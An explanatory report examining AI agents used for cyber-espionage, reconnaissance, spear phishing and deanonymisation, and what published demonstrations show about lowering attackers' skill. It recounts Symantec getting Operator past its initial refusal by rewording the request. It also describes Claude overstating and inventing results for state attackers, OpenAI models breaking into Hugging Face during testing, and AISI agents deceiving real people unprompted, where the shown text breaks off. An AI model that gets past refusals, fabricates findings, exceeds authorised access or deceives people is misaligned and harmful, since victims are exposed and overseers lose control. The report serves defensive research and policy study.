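# Proof-of-concept AI agents for cyber-espionage and threat emulation: what the demonstrations show about near-term misuse

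## What these agents are and what kinds of evidence exist

Cyber-espionage is the theft of information from computer systems in secret, usually by or for a state, sometimes for a company or a criminal group. It has long required people to research a target, deceive its staff, find a way into its network and recognise what is worth copying. In recent years, security companies, academic researchers and AI laboratories have published demonstrations in which software agents built on language models do parts of this work. Many of these are proofs of concept, which show that a system can do something at least once under stated conditions. Defenders can use the same agents to imitate attackers and find weaknesses in their own organisations.

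The risk of near-term misuse depends heavily on how much skill an attacker needs when using an agent. An agent that only speeds up work an expert could already do lets each capable attacker do more without adding to their number, while one that lets a beginner complete an intrusion creates new attackers. The skill floor is the least expertise a person needs to complete a given attack, and the published evidence varies widely in how much it shows about it.

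### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. A chatbot answers a person's questions, and the person decides what to do with the answers. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that acts in repeated steps towards a goal. The person who sets the goal and supervises the work is the operator, written in lower case to distinguish the role from Operator, an agent sold by OpenAI and mentioned below.

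These agents work in a loop. The operator states a goal in ordinary language. The model receives the goal and a description of the tools it may use, then writes an action, such as running a search or opening a page. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to write its next action, and the loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished or someone stops it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the simplest version to developers as a loop of alternating model calls and tool calls.

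The agent framework is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, keeps the agent's notes and divides up its work, sometimes among several copies of the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls this software "scaffolding" and notes that outside groups have reportedly used it to get stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured. A result therefore depends on both the model and the framework, and a better framework can change it even when the model stays the same.

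Mistakes can also accumulate in the loop. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot repair its errors will finish a fifty-step task only about 36% of the time. Real agents can often notice an error and try again, so this estimate is too low for them, but it shows why recovery matters so much. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of February 2026, long attacks still needed people partly because agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors.

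### The stages of an operation

The usual vocabulary for what attackers do comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that investigators have observed in real incidents. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains it, sorts the techniques under fifteen "tactics", each of them a goal that an attacker has at some point in an intrusion. For espionage, six stages are enough to follow most of the evidence:

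- Choosing targets: the attacker decides which organisations and people hold the information it wants. (ATT&CK has no separate tactic for this.)
- Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information for planning, such as who works at the target and what software it runs.
- Gaining access: the attacker gets into the network, through a software flaw, a stolen password or social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information.
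- Lateral movement: the attacker moves from the first compromised computer to others in the same network.
- Collection: the attacker gathers the files, messages or records that serve its goal.
- Exfiltration: the attacker copies that material out of the victim's systems.

Real operations do not go through these tactics in order. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi*, a textbook chapter on ATT&CK, explains that the sequence varies with the target and with the attacker's skills and resources, which is why the catalogue leaves its tactics unordered. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls the catalogue "retrospective and observational", which makes it better suited to studying incidents than to forecasting the behaviour of attackers who have not yet acted. It has nevertheless begun to cover AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026),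 the October 2026 release added techniques that rely on AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

### How emulation differs from attack

Under the standard definition, whether something counts as an attack depends on permission. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, uses the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which describes an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or make unauthorised use of it.

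Threat emulation is the authorised imitation of a known attacker's behaviour to test defences. The people who do it are called a red team. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized" to emulate an adversary, with the aim of improving the organisation's security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A companion entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, describes an exercise in which the defenders resist the red team over a significant period, in realistic working conditions and under agreed rules. The owner of the systems has therefore consented, and the exercise produces a list of things to fix.

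Practitioners also distinguish emulation from simulation. *What's in a name?* (2020), from the security company NVISO, reserves "emulation" for copying one particular group, chosen because it is likely to target the organisation, and uses "simulation" for an exercise with any techniques that work in the organisation's environment. Many AI demonstrations are simulations in this sense. They show what an agent can do, but inferring what an actual espionage group would do with it requires further argument.

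Individual steps in threat emulation and in a real attack can look identical. The same network scan is a service or a crime depending on a contract that the model never sees. This makes safeguards, meaning a model's refusals and the provider's monitoring and account bans, hard to apply. Nick Biasini of Cisco told Axios, in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), that he had hoped for more protection from the models, but that they are "in a tough spot" because they must also serve people who look for vulnerabilities or do red teaming for a living.

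### Symantec's demonstration with Operator

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), published on 23 January, presented Operator as an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser. The security company Symantec then tested Operator to find out whether an agent could carry out an attack from end to end with minimal human intervention. Symantec described the test in a post, *AI*, which SC Media dates to 13 March.

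The researchers asked Operator to identify the person who held a certain role at their organisation, find that person's email address, write a script to gather information about a computer, and email the script to the person with a convincing message. The target was a member of the researchers' own team.

Operator at first refused, on the grounds that the job involved unsolicited email and potentially sensitive information and might violate privacy and security policies. After the researchers changed their request, Operator carried out all four tasks. The colleague's name and job title are all over the web, and Operator found the name quickly. The email address was not public and took longer, but Operator inferred it correctly. It read several web pages about the scripting language, wrote the script, and sent an email urging the colleague to run it. The email used an invented name and came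 from an account the researchers had created for the test. Symantec judged the message "reasonably convincing".

Of the six stages, Operator did some reconnaissance and took the first step in trying to gain access. Symantec's description ends when the email is sent. Nobody tested whether an unsuspecting employee would have run the script, and there was no lateral movement, collection or exfiltration. People also did more of the work than "end to end" suggests. They picked the organisation, split the job into four parts, set up the account and got past the refusal. These steps take little knowledge of hacking, and a complete beginner could not have written the script alone. But a script that lists a computer's details is elementary, and Symantec itself called the tasks relatively straightforward compared with what a skilled attacker can do. Symantec also described an agent that breaches a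 named company on a one-line instruction, but this was a prediction.

The post reports no failure rate and no comparison with a person doing the same job. It also describes Operator at only one point in its short life, since OpenAI merged the product into ChatGPT in July 2025.

### Six kinds of public evidence

One documented success in a staged demonstration like Symantec's is enough to show that a commercial agent can be made to research a person and send them a deceptive email. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, because the people staging the demonstration choose the target, decide when to stop and publish the run that worked. Many of them also sell protection against the thing they demonstrate. Their commercial interest doesn't discredit the result, but it is a reason to ask how many runs came before it.

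In a laboratory experiment, researchers fix the conditions, repeat the task and count failures as well as successes. They vary one factor at a time, so they can tell whether a different model, framework or piece of starting information changed the result. They cannot easily vary the laboratory setting itself, so their findings may not hold elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that results from tests in which a model reads a program's source code do not carry over reliably to settings where the attacker has no access to that code. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the adversary and try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, has a similar limit. Zhang notes that the outcome depends on who the specialists are and what resources they have.

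Benchmarks make models easier to compare, but at the expense of realism. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. In security, the tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is more realistic because it is an isolated network built for practising or measuring attacks and defences. Researchers can use both to run many models through the same test and track progress over time, but the scores depend heavily on the test. Bengio and colleagues cite one AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 competition for high-school students but solved no challenges in a professional one.

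Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Evaluators often report "pass@*k*", the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty therefore has about a 23% chance with five attempts and over 99% with a hundred. Zhang asks which of these two figures better reflects the time and money that a given attacker has. The hundred-attempt figure suits an attacker who can try quietly for months, while one whom defenders will notice after a few failures has a chance closer to the five-attempt figure, or lower.

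Benchmark scores can overstate or understate risk. A model will score too high if its training data included the test questions. It will score too low if it runs in a poor framework, or if the rules count a run as failed when a human operator would have fixed the problem in a minute. Because of this second kind of error, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

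None of this evidence measures uplift, the improvement in people's results that comes from having AI. The direct way to measure it is a controlled trial in which one group has the AI and a comparable group does not. Such trials provide evidence that no benchmark can about the skill floor, the minimum skill an attacker needs. However, their results hold for the participants, time limit and tasks that the organisers chose, and Zhang warns that decision-makers often rely on them without clearly understanding how far they generalise.

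Misuse reports from the companies that provide the models cover real attackers. A provider can see what its customers ask for and how its model responds, so it can document intent and actual victims, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. It cannot see the use of other companies' models, or of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unobserved. Nor can it describe misuse it failed to detect. Trends in these reports are especially hard to interpret. In a 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that the share of malicious actors it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year under study. Anthropic devised the risk scores itself and applied them to the actors it had identified, so the rise might reflect bolder attackers, better detection or both.

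Outsiders can seldom check a provider's account, and repetition can make it look better supported than it is. For example, ATT&CK now has a detailed entry for the 2025 campaign, but MITRE cites the same reference for every technique in it. The entry is a convenient index to the reported facts but adds no independent evidence for them.

Logs recovered from attackers provide evidence that does not depend on AI providers. Coding agents leave session records on the machines where they run, and attackers are sometimes careless with those machines. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, draws on such records. Researchers at OALABS recovered over 1,000 agent sessions from a single compromised server, as Help Net Security reported in *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). These logs are the most direct field evidence about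 attackers' skill. They contain the operator's instructions alongside the agent's actions, so a reader can see which of the two supplied the knowledge. They are a poor basis for estimating how common these attacks or methods are, because they come from attackers who left their records exposed and underrepresent those who cover their tracks, presumably including state espionage groups. A log can also contain an agent's false report of its own success, so a claimed break-in needs confirmation from the victim's side.

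## Three readings of what the demonstrations prove

People who study these demonstrations and incidents disagree about what they prove. Some conclude that agents now replace an attacker's skill, so attackers need less of it. Others think agents mainly make already skilled attackers more effective. Sceptics say the demonstrations are weak evidence about real attacks and that their publishers often oversell them.

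### The case that agents replace skill

The best-known version of this argument comes from Anthropic, whose Claude model Chinese state-sponsored attackers used for much of an espionage campaign in 2025. The reasoning in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) has four steps:

1. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools made for security testing, and very little on tools of their own.
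2. Their own development work went into software that connected those tools to the model. Their capability therefore came from coordinating ordinary resources rather than from technical invention.
3. Anyone can get the tools, and models are getting better at coordinating them without help.
4. Less experienced and less well-funded groups can therefore "potentially" carry out large attacks of the same kind.

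The word "potentially" matters because extending this case to less experienced groups was a forecast. Anthropic described the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and they had built the connecting software themselves.

By September 2026 Anthropic was presenting the forecast as fact. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator. Each kept up a campaign against many victims that Anthropic judged would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic added that public agent frameworks now provide much of the connecting software, which removes the obstacle that the 2025 attackers had to overcome themselves. It also acknowledged that it had chosen its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

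The 832 banned accounts behind the rising risk scores described earlier are a broader sample. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, concluded that what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how an attacker gets an agent to chain the stages of an attack together. Technical skill correlated with the rest of the risk score at only *r* = 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. But the scores measure how worrying an account's use of AI was, not whether its attacks worked, so skilled attackers might still succeed far more often.

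RAND, an American research institute, reached a similar conclusion by comparing people with agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that an agent available in April 2026 solved security challenges that most people using 2025 chatbots had failed to solve. The instructions it was given contained no meaningful security knowledge. The argument is that a person giving such instructions needs no expertise beyond the ability to install the agent, and a chatbot can help with that. This conclusion depends on how closely the challenges resemble real attacks.

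AI agents could also make more targets worth attacking by making each attempt cheaper. An attack is worth attempting when *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker stands to gain and *C* is the cost of an attempt. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each takes $1,000 of skilled labour, only targets worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If each attempt costs $1, the threshold falls to $100. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built an agent that operates inside a network after an attacker has gained access. One engineer built it in a week. Palisade put the running cost at under $1 per operation and argued that this "shifts the economics for attackers".

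Low running costs alone do not reduce the skill an attacker needs, since Palisade's engineer supplied expertise when building the agent. Beginners benefit if someone gives or sells them a finished agent. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, found that the underground market for illicit AI tools had matured in 2025 and "lowered the barrier to entry" for unsophisticated and poorly resourced attackers.

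### The case that agents multiply skill

An agent can do the work between an instruction and a result, but someone still needs the expertise to choose a sensible goal, notice when the result is wrong and know how to improve it. On this view, agents therefore give the most help to people who are already capable.

Cisco Talos drew this conclusion from attackers' session records, finding that a person's skill "largely determines" how effectively they can use AI. Unskilled attackers produced malware that worked but did little, and they could not improve it. For skilled attackers, AI was a "true force multiplier". Talos does not claim that complete beginners gain nothing from AI.

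Some of Anthropic's own findings support this argument. Anthropic reported that in the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Someone who cannot tell a real discovery from a false one would get less out of the same agent. Guru and colleagues also found that 69% of the accounts they studied used models to develop malware and other capabilities, while only 6.5% used them for lateral movement, which requires decisions inside an unfamiliar network. If agents had already replaced skill at every stage, one might expect more people to use them for it. However, some of the accounts may have lost access before they got that far.

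OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) gives the most explicit account of modest gains. It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity was consistent with Chinese state espionage. The users wrote phishing emails in several languages and debugged their own tools, and OpenAI judged that they mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". The likely benefits were fewer language errors, faster coding and quicker adjustments when something failed. OpenAI considered the users technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the details of an encryption method with the model, then protected their traffic with a simple fixed key. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat-intelligence engineering, told reporters that across all the cases the company had disrupted, it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to the television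 station WPTV.

"Not new capabilities" can mean not new to the world or not new to the user. A technique that experts have used for years is still new to a beginner who could not use it before. The users in the espionage case already had working methods, so the case shows what AI added for them but little about what it would add for beginners.

The finding is also more than a year old, and it concerns people who consulted a chatbot. OpenAI's later threat reports have mostly dealt with other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams, influence operations and suspicious approaches to US officials and analysts. The June, August and October reports, the last titled *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, concern influence operations. None of these is a new assessment of how much AI helps people break into networks.

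OpenAI took a very different tone in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. It advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations need "continuous human direction" and predicted that attackers would adopt groups of cooperating agents. The model mainly responsible was never meant for public use, so the incident does not show what ordinary attackers could do at the time. But given this report, "incremental efficiency" is best read as describing how attackers used ChatGPT in 2025, rather than what OpenAI now thinks agents can do.

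### The case that demonstrations are weak evidence

Sceptics need not deny that agents are dangerous. Their objection is to the inference. A demonstration should change someone's mind only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim behind it were false:

new odds = old odds × P(demonstration | claim true) ÷ P(demonstration | claim false)

Suppose a security company would publish an alarming demonstration with probability 0.9 if agents seriously threatened real organisations, and with probability 0.6 if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who thought a serious threat was 50% likely before seeing the demonstration should raise that only to 60%.

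Critics say missing technical detail is one of several things that keep this ratio low. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, relayed a researcher's request for traces that defenders could look for in their own networks. Without them, outsiders have little to check. After Anthropic's September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted an anonymous post on X that similarly objected that the company's claims "cannot be verified".

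Another objection is that defenders have known these tools for years, so AI may have changed less than the headlines suggest. The same reader on Schneier's blog cited the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thinks most organisations just need better basic defences. Laboratory targets are often even easier to attack because nobody is defending them. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own challenges and recommend that future tests include active defenders.

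AI companies have a commercial interest here, as security companies do, because they benefit when people believe their models are powerful. Anthropic ended its 2025 report by urging security teams to try AI for defence, and one of Schneier's readers predicted that managers would pay for it. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that attackers had got around Claude's safeguards and that Claude had given them false results, neither of which helps to sell the model. A publisher's commercial interest is a reason to discount its interpretation more than admissions like these.

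Anthropic and its critics draw opposite conclusions from the use of familiar tools. Free attack tools existed long before agents did, but they did not turn every beginner into a capable intruder, presumably because few people had the skill to use them well. An agent with that skill therefore matters even if it invents nothing. But the critics are right that defenders already know what many of these tools look like in use, which should make the attacks easier to detect.

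### Where the views are compatible

The three views are compatible. In May 2026, Google described AI models as "expert-level force multipliers" for attackers and, in the next sentence, noted that they lower the barrier to developing sophisticated exploits.

Both can be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent raises a beginner's chance of completing a certain intrusion from 1% to 20%, and an expert's from 40% to 90%. The beginner's chance is now twenty times as high, while the expert's has little more than doubled. But the expert has gained 50 percentage points to the beginner's 19, and is still far more likely to succeed. So the skill floor has fallen, but skill still largely determines the outcome. A sceptic could accept that this is possible but point out that nobody has measured these four percentages for real intrusions.

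The answer may also differ from one task to another. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat-intelligence work, said in April 2026 that the skills needed to scan for vulnerabilities and write code were becoming more accessible, but that some capabilities still required technical understanding. Some findings appear to contradict each other only because they come from different dates. OpenAI's users in 2025 had a chatbot, whereas RAND tested an agent the following spring.

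### Where they part

The most important disagreement is over how much expertise the operator supplies. Working time is a poor measure of this, because an operator who approves an agent's plan in five minutes may be drawing on ten years of experience or on none. The operator's instructions to the agent are more informative, as are tests that give the same agent to people with different levels of skill. If beginners kept failing at intrusions that experts completed, that would be strong evidence against the claim that agents replace skill, whereas if the gap almost disappeared, that would be strong evidence against the view that agents multiply it. The sceptics' case would weaken if independently recovered logs, backed by confirmation from victims, matched what the demonstrations had suggested.

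An expert can set up an agent and then leave it to work alone, so how much the agent does unaided is a separate question. OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability sets a demanding standard for autonomy. One way for a model to reach it is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". If beginners could buy an agent that did this reliably, their own skill would matter little, and it would be hard to argue that the demonstrations had exaggerated the danger. The view that agents replace skill would be weaker if they regularly stalled until a specialist intervened, or worked only in frameworks that specialists had tailored to the target.

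OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the designation to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That is the other way to meet the standard, and it covers only part of an espionage operation. Fast attacks do not settle the matter either. According to CyberInsider, Google has described a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, but we cannot tell from the time alone how much the criminal knew.

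The views also lead to different expectations about real defences. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that beginners can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That prediction would matter much less if ordinary monitoring routinely stopped beginners' agents before they did any damage. Those who see agents as multipliers should expect defences to widen the gap between experts and beginners, because avoiding detection takes judgement. If the gap stayed the same or narrowed, that would be evidence against their view. Sceptics would be wrong to discount tests on undefended targets if agents did nearly as well against active defenders. Hutchins's remark about basic defences is a problem for sceptics. If most organisations lack them, an agent can do harm without beating good defences, and an undefended test network is more realistic than it appears.

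Finally, people disagree about whether publishing a demonstration spreads the capability. Joyce said that Google had seen attackers using a tool designed for red teams, and Anthropic found that the operating model it documented in 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Neither observation shows that publication was the cause, because attackers with access to similar models could have had the same idea independently. Evidence that beginners had succeeded with a published framework unchanged would undermine the multiplier view, while the claim that agents replace skill would be undermined if only experts could make such frameworks work. Sceptics who think that publications contain little of substance would have to reconsider if investigators traced successful attacks to those publications. Traces of a past intrusion mainly help defenders, but the fuller technical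 detail that sceptics request could also help the next attacker if it explained how an agent carried out the intrusion.

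## How well agents research and deceive people

Some of the best experimental evidence on how agents could aid espionage covers the early stages, looking people up and writing to them, because researchers can test these without breaking into anything. Several teams have measured how often an agent found correct information about real people, or how often people clicked links in its messages. Most of the phishing experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

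### Finding information about people

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, tested how well commercial models from July 2024 could collect information about computer science professors at ten leading universities. Given only a university's name, an agent had to list the professors and find their email addresses, phone numbers, offices and web pages. With web search and browsing tools, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly named 570 professors. It found email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 612 professors, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task. The researchers relied on the information being public rather than on the professors' consent.

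The 95.9% figure is a pass@5 score, meaning the researchers asked for each detail five times and counted a success if any answer matched what was online. A single attempt could do less well. The paper's abstract calls the figure "precision", which normally means the share of a system's answers that are correct. Web access greatly improved accuracy. Without it, only 795 of the 1,384 names Claude produced were right.

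Professors are easy to research because universities publish their details. *Artificial Scams*, Maroni's master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano (2024–25), describes a system with a harder task. Given only an email address, it had to identify the owner, find that person's social media profiles, and pick a topic that would interest them. Maroni tested the parts separately. The system's guesses included the right name for 91% of addresses in one company's standard format, but only 56% of personal addresses. When it had to choose one full name, it was right about half the time.

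These errors carried through to the later steps. In 85.5% of cases, the system chose a topic that suited the profile it had found, but the topic suited the actual person in only 50.5%. An operator who looked only at the finished email might see nothing wrong.

An agent does much better when it starts with more information. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to research study volunteers who had already stated their university and field. The researchers judged 88% of the resulting profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else.

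Some attackers want to find out who is behind an anonymous account. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using models current in early 2026. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Its precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

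People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues expect most anonymous accounts to be harder to identify. They also tested the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent apparently identified nine correctly, misidentified two, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the true number of correct matches is uncertain.

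To work at a larger scale, the same team replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of model calls and tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. This system found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models. These rates imply a wrong answer for about one profile in 220. Every profile in the test had a matching account, which an attacker could not assume. If only one profile in 100 had a match and the system made errors at the same rate, about half of its answers would be wrong.

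Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their system used, but using those clues now costs less. People who have posted more are still easier to find. In a separate test on film discussions on Reddit, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Writing a convincing message

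Kim and colleagues also had models write social media posts in the names of 50 of the professors. Three language models then voted on whether each post seemed to be by the professor named. They accepted 93.9% of the GPT-4o agent's posts recommending research on AI, but only 73.5% of its posts claiming that language models are highly secure against misuse. Human reviewers agreed with the models' verdicts on more than 90% of a sample.

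These numbers measure whether a post looks plausible to a stranger. The judges had no genuine posts on the same subjects for comparison, and the test did not involve the professors' colleagues or students. The test was also fairly easy to pass, since the judges accepted 75.5% of the posts recommending AI research even when GPT-4o wrote them without looking anything up.

To test spear phishing, Kim and colleagues recruited 60 people who agreed to let the agents search for them online. Each person read seven emails that models had written given only that person's email address, and said what they would do on receiving them. Giving Claude a search tool raised the number who said they would click from 13 to 16, and giving GPT-4o one raised it from 6 to 12. For the most successful of the seven types of email, 28 people (46.67%) said they would click. The abstract says that agents "boosted" the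 click rate by this amount, but the figure is the total share who said they would click, not an increase, and no one actually clicked.

The emails were much more accurate for some recipients than for others. Up to 41% of the participants who worked outside universities said that none of the information in an email was true of them, compared with at most 12% of the academic researchers.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how much personal detail helps phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their employer, job and responsibilities, as well as a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote emails using different amounts of this information. The participants had consented and knew that the emails were simulated phishing.

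Each of the three increases in personal detail raised by 28% the odds that a person would say they would click. If 20% said they would click on the least personal email, about 34% would say so for the most personal one. But wrong, vague or out-of-place details made people more suspicious. Francia and colleagues got their details from the participants themselves, so their agent could not make the mistake Maroni's did of picking the wrong person. Among people who did not intend to click, more detail meant fewer would report the email and more would just delete it. This hurts defenders, who rely on reports to find out that an attack is under way.

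### What happens in real inboxes

People may not do at work what they say they would do in a survey. Heiding and colleagues and Maroni both sent emails to real inboxes. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial that also did this and was by far the largest.

| Trial | Recipients | What they had agreed to | Models | Clicks on automated personal emails | Clicks on other emails |
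|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers recruited through universities, in four groups | "Targeted marketing emails"; the researchers explained the deception afterwards | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 54%; 56% if a person could correct them | Generic 12%; written by experts 54% |
| Maroni | 28 computer science students and 28 other engineering students | The first group volunteered; the second was in the university's phishing-awareness programme | Not named in the thesis summary | 29% (8 of 28) | Generic 4% (1 of 28) |
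| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 staff at a German university | No individual consent; the university told staff to expect phishing training | Small open-weight models (2024–25) | 10.0% | Generic 3.7% and 4.1%; tailored by hand 24.2% |

An earlier version of Heiding's paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, described the automated emails as "350% better than the control group". The calculation is:

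(54% − 12%) ÷ 12% = 3.5, or 350%

The automated emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the generic ones. The published percentages fit 14 of 26 recipients clicking in the automated group and 3 of 26 in the control group, which received generic emails. Those counts give an increase of 367%, but one more click in the control group would have made it 250%, and one fewer would have made it 600%. The 95% confidence interval for the control group's click rate is about 4% to 29%.

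The result also depends on which generic email serves as the control. Heiding's team toned down a real spam message until email programs stopped blocking it. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study by Heiding's group, reported click rates of 19% to 28% for its control emails. Compared with those rates, 54% would be an improvement of only 93% to 184%. The difference in percentage points is steadier. It was 42 points in the newer study, and one more or fewer click in the control group would have changed it by only about four.

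The claim that the agent matched human experts also needs qualifying, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the agent tailored each message to its recipient. A formatting error affected 11 of the experts' 24 emails, yet 72% of the people who received those clicked, which leaves about 5 clicks among the other 13 recipients (38%). Human correction seemed to add two percentage points to the click rate, but the figures fit 14 clicks in each group, so they are not evidence of a benefit.

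Czybik and colleagues made a fairer comparison with human work. A researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same kind of public information as the models. About 24% of these recipients clicked, compared with 10% of those sent automated emails. The models were much weaker than the best commercial ones, so the gap may since have shrunk, but the result is still some evidence that human skill improved each message.

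In the university trial, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of between one and a half and two when all recipients had public information online. The published figures are higher, but they compare groups that differ. Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, from 3.7% for one generic email to 10.0%. Their institute's announcement, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, puts the increase at 2.4 times, which matches a comparison with the 4.1% for the other generic email. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent each generic email to 300 people who did have such information. About 7% of them clicked on the one written by a model and 5% on the one written by a person, compared with 10.0% for personalised emails.

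More information about a person did not make the automated emails more effective. People with the most public information about them clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from the specific facts in them. People with a large public presence may also be more used to hearing from strangers.

Maroni's result is less certain because she recruited her two groups in different ways. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 8 clicks against 1 only about one time in forty, but students who volunteer for a study may be more willing to open its emails. None of the five people whose names the system got wrong clicked. That fits Francia's finding about wrong details, but with only five people, there was about a 12% chance that none would click even if they were as likely to as everyone else.

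The 54% and 10% rates from the two trials cannot be compared directly, because Heiding's volunteers expected emails related to their interests, while the German staff expected phishing. BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger than the German trial found, because the staff had had security training and the models were simple. However, the university let the emails through its spam filter, which a real attacker could not arrange.

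### Why a click is not a compromise

Clicking on a link may give an attacker nothing, because the person usually has to do something more, such as type a password into a fake page or run a file. A stolen password then has to work, and the account has to lead to something valuable. In Heiding's trial the link led only to a survey, so the trial measured none of these later steps.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study by Bethany and colleagues at a large educational organisation, also tracked whether people entered data after clicking. Of the 684 people who received emails written by a model, 452 opened them, 87 (12.7%) clicked and 35 (5.1%) entered data. Even a real password might not have given an attacker access if the account also required a second form of identification.

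Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link makes the attacker money, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing. There, between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35%. At the median, 100 automated emails would produce 54 clicks and between one and two successes. The researchers assumed each success was worth $136, so 100 emails would bring in about $172 and cost about $5 to write and send.

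A low success rate is less of an obstacle when the attacker can use any victim, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of emails sent. If each email has a 0.5% chance of yielding a usable password, and the recipients act independently, 500 emails have about a 92% chance of yielding at least one. An attacker who needs one particular official's account has only a 0.5% chance, unless they can try repeatedly without being noticed. Sending more emails also makes it more likely that someone will report one.

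### Deception that nobody asked for

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people without being told to, during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents' task was to solve a challenge in a cyber range. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the full extent of the models' abilities.

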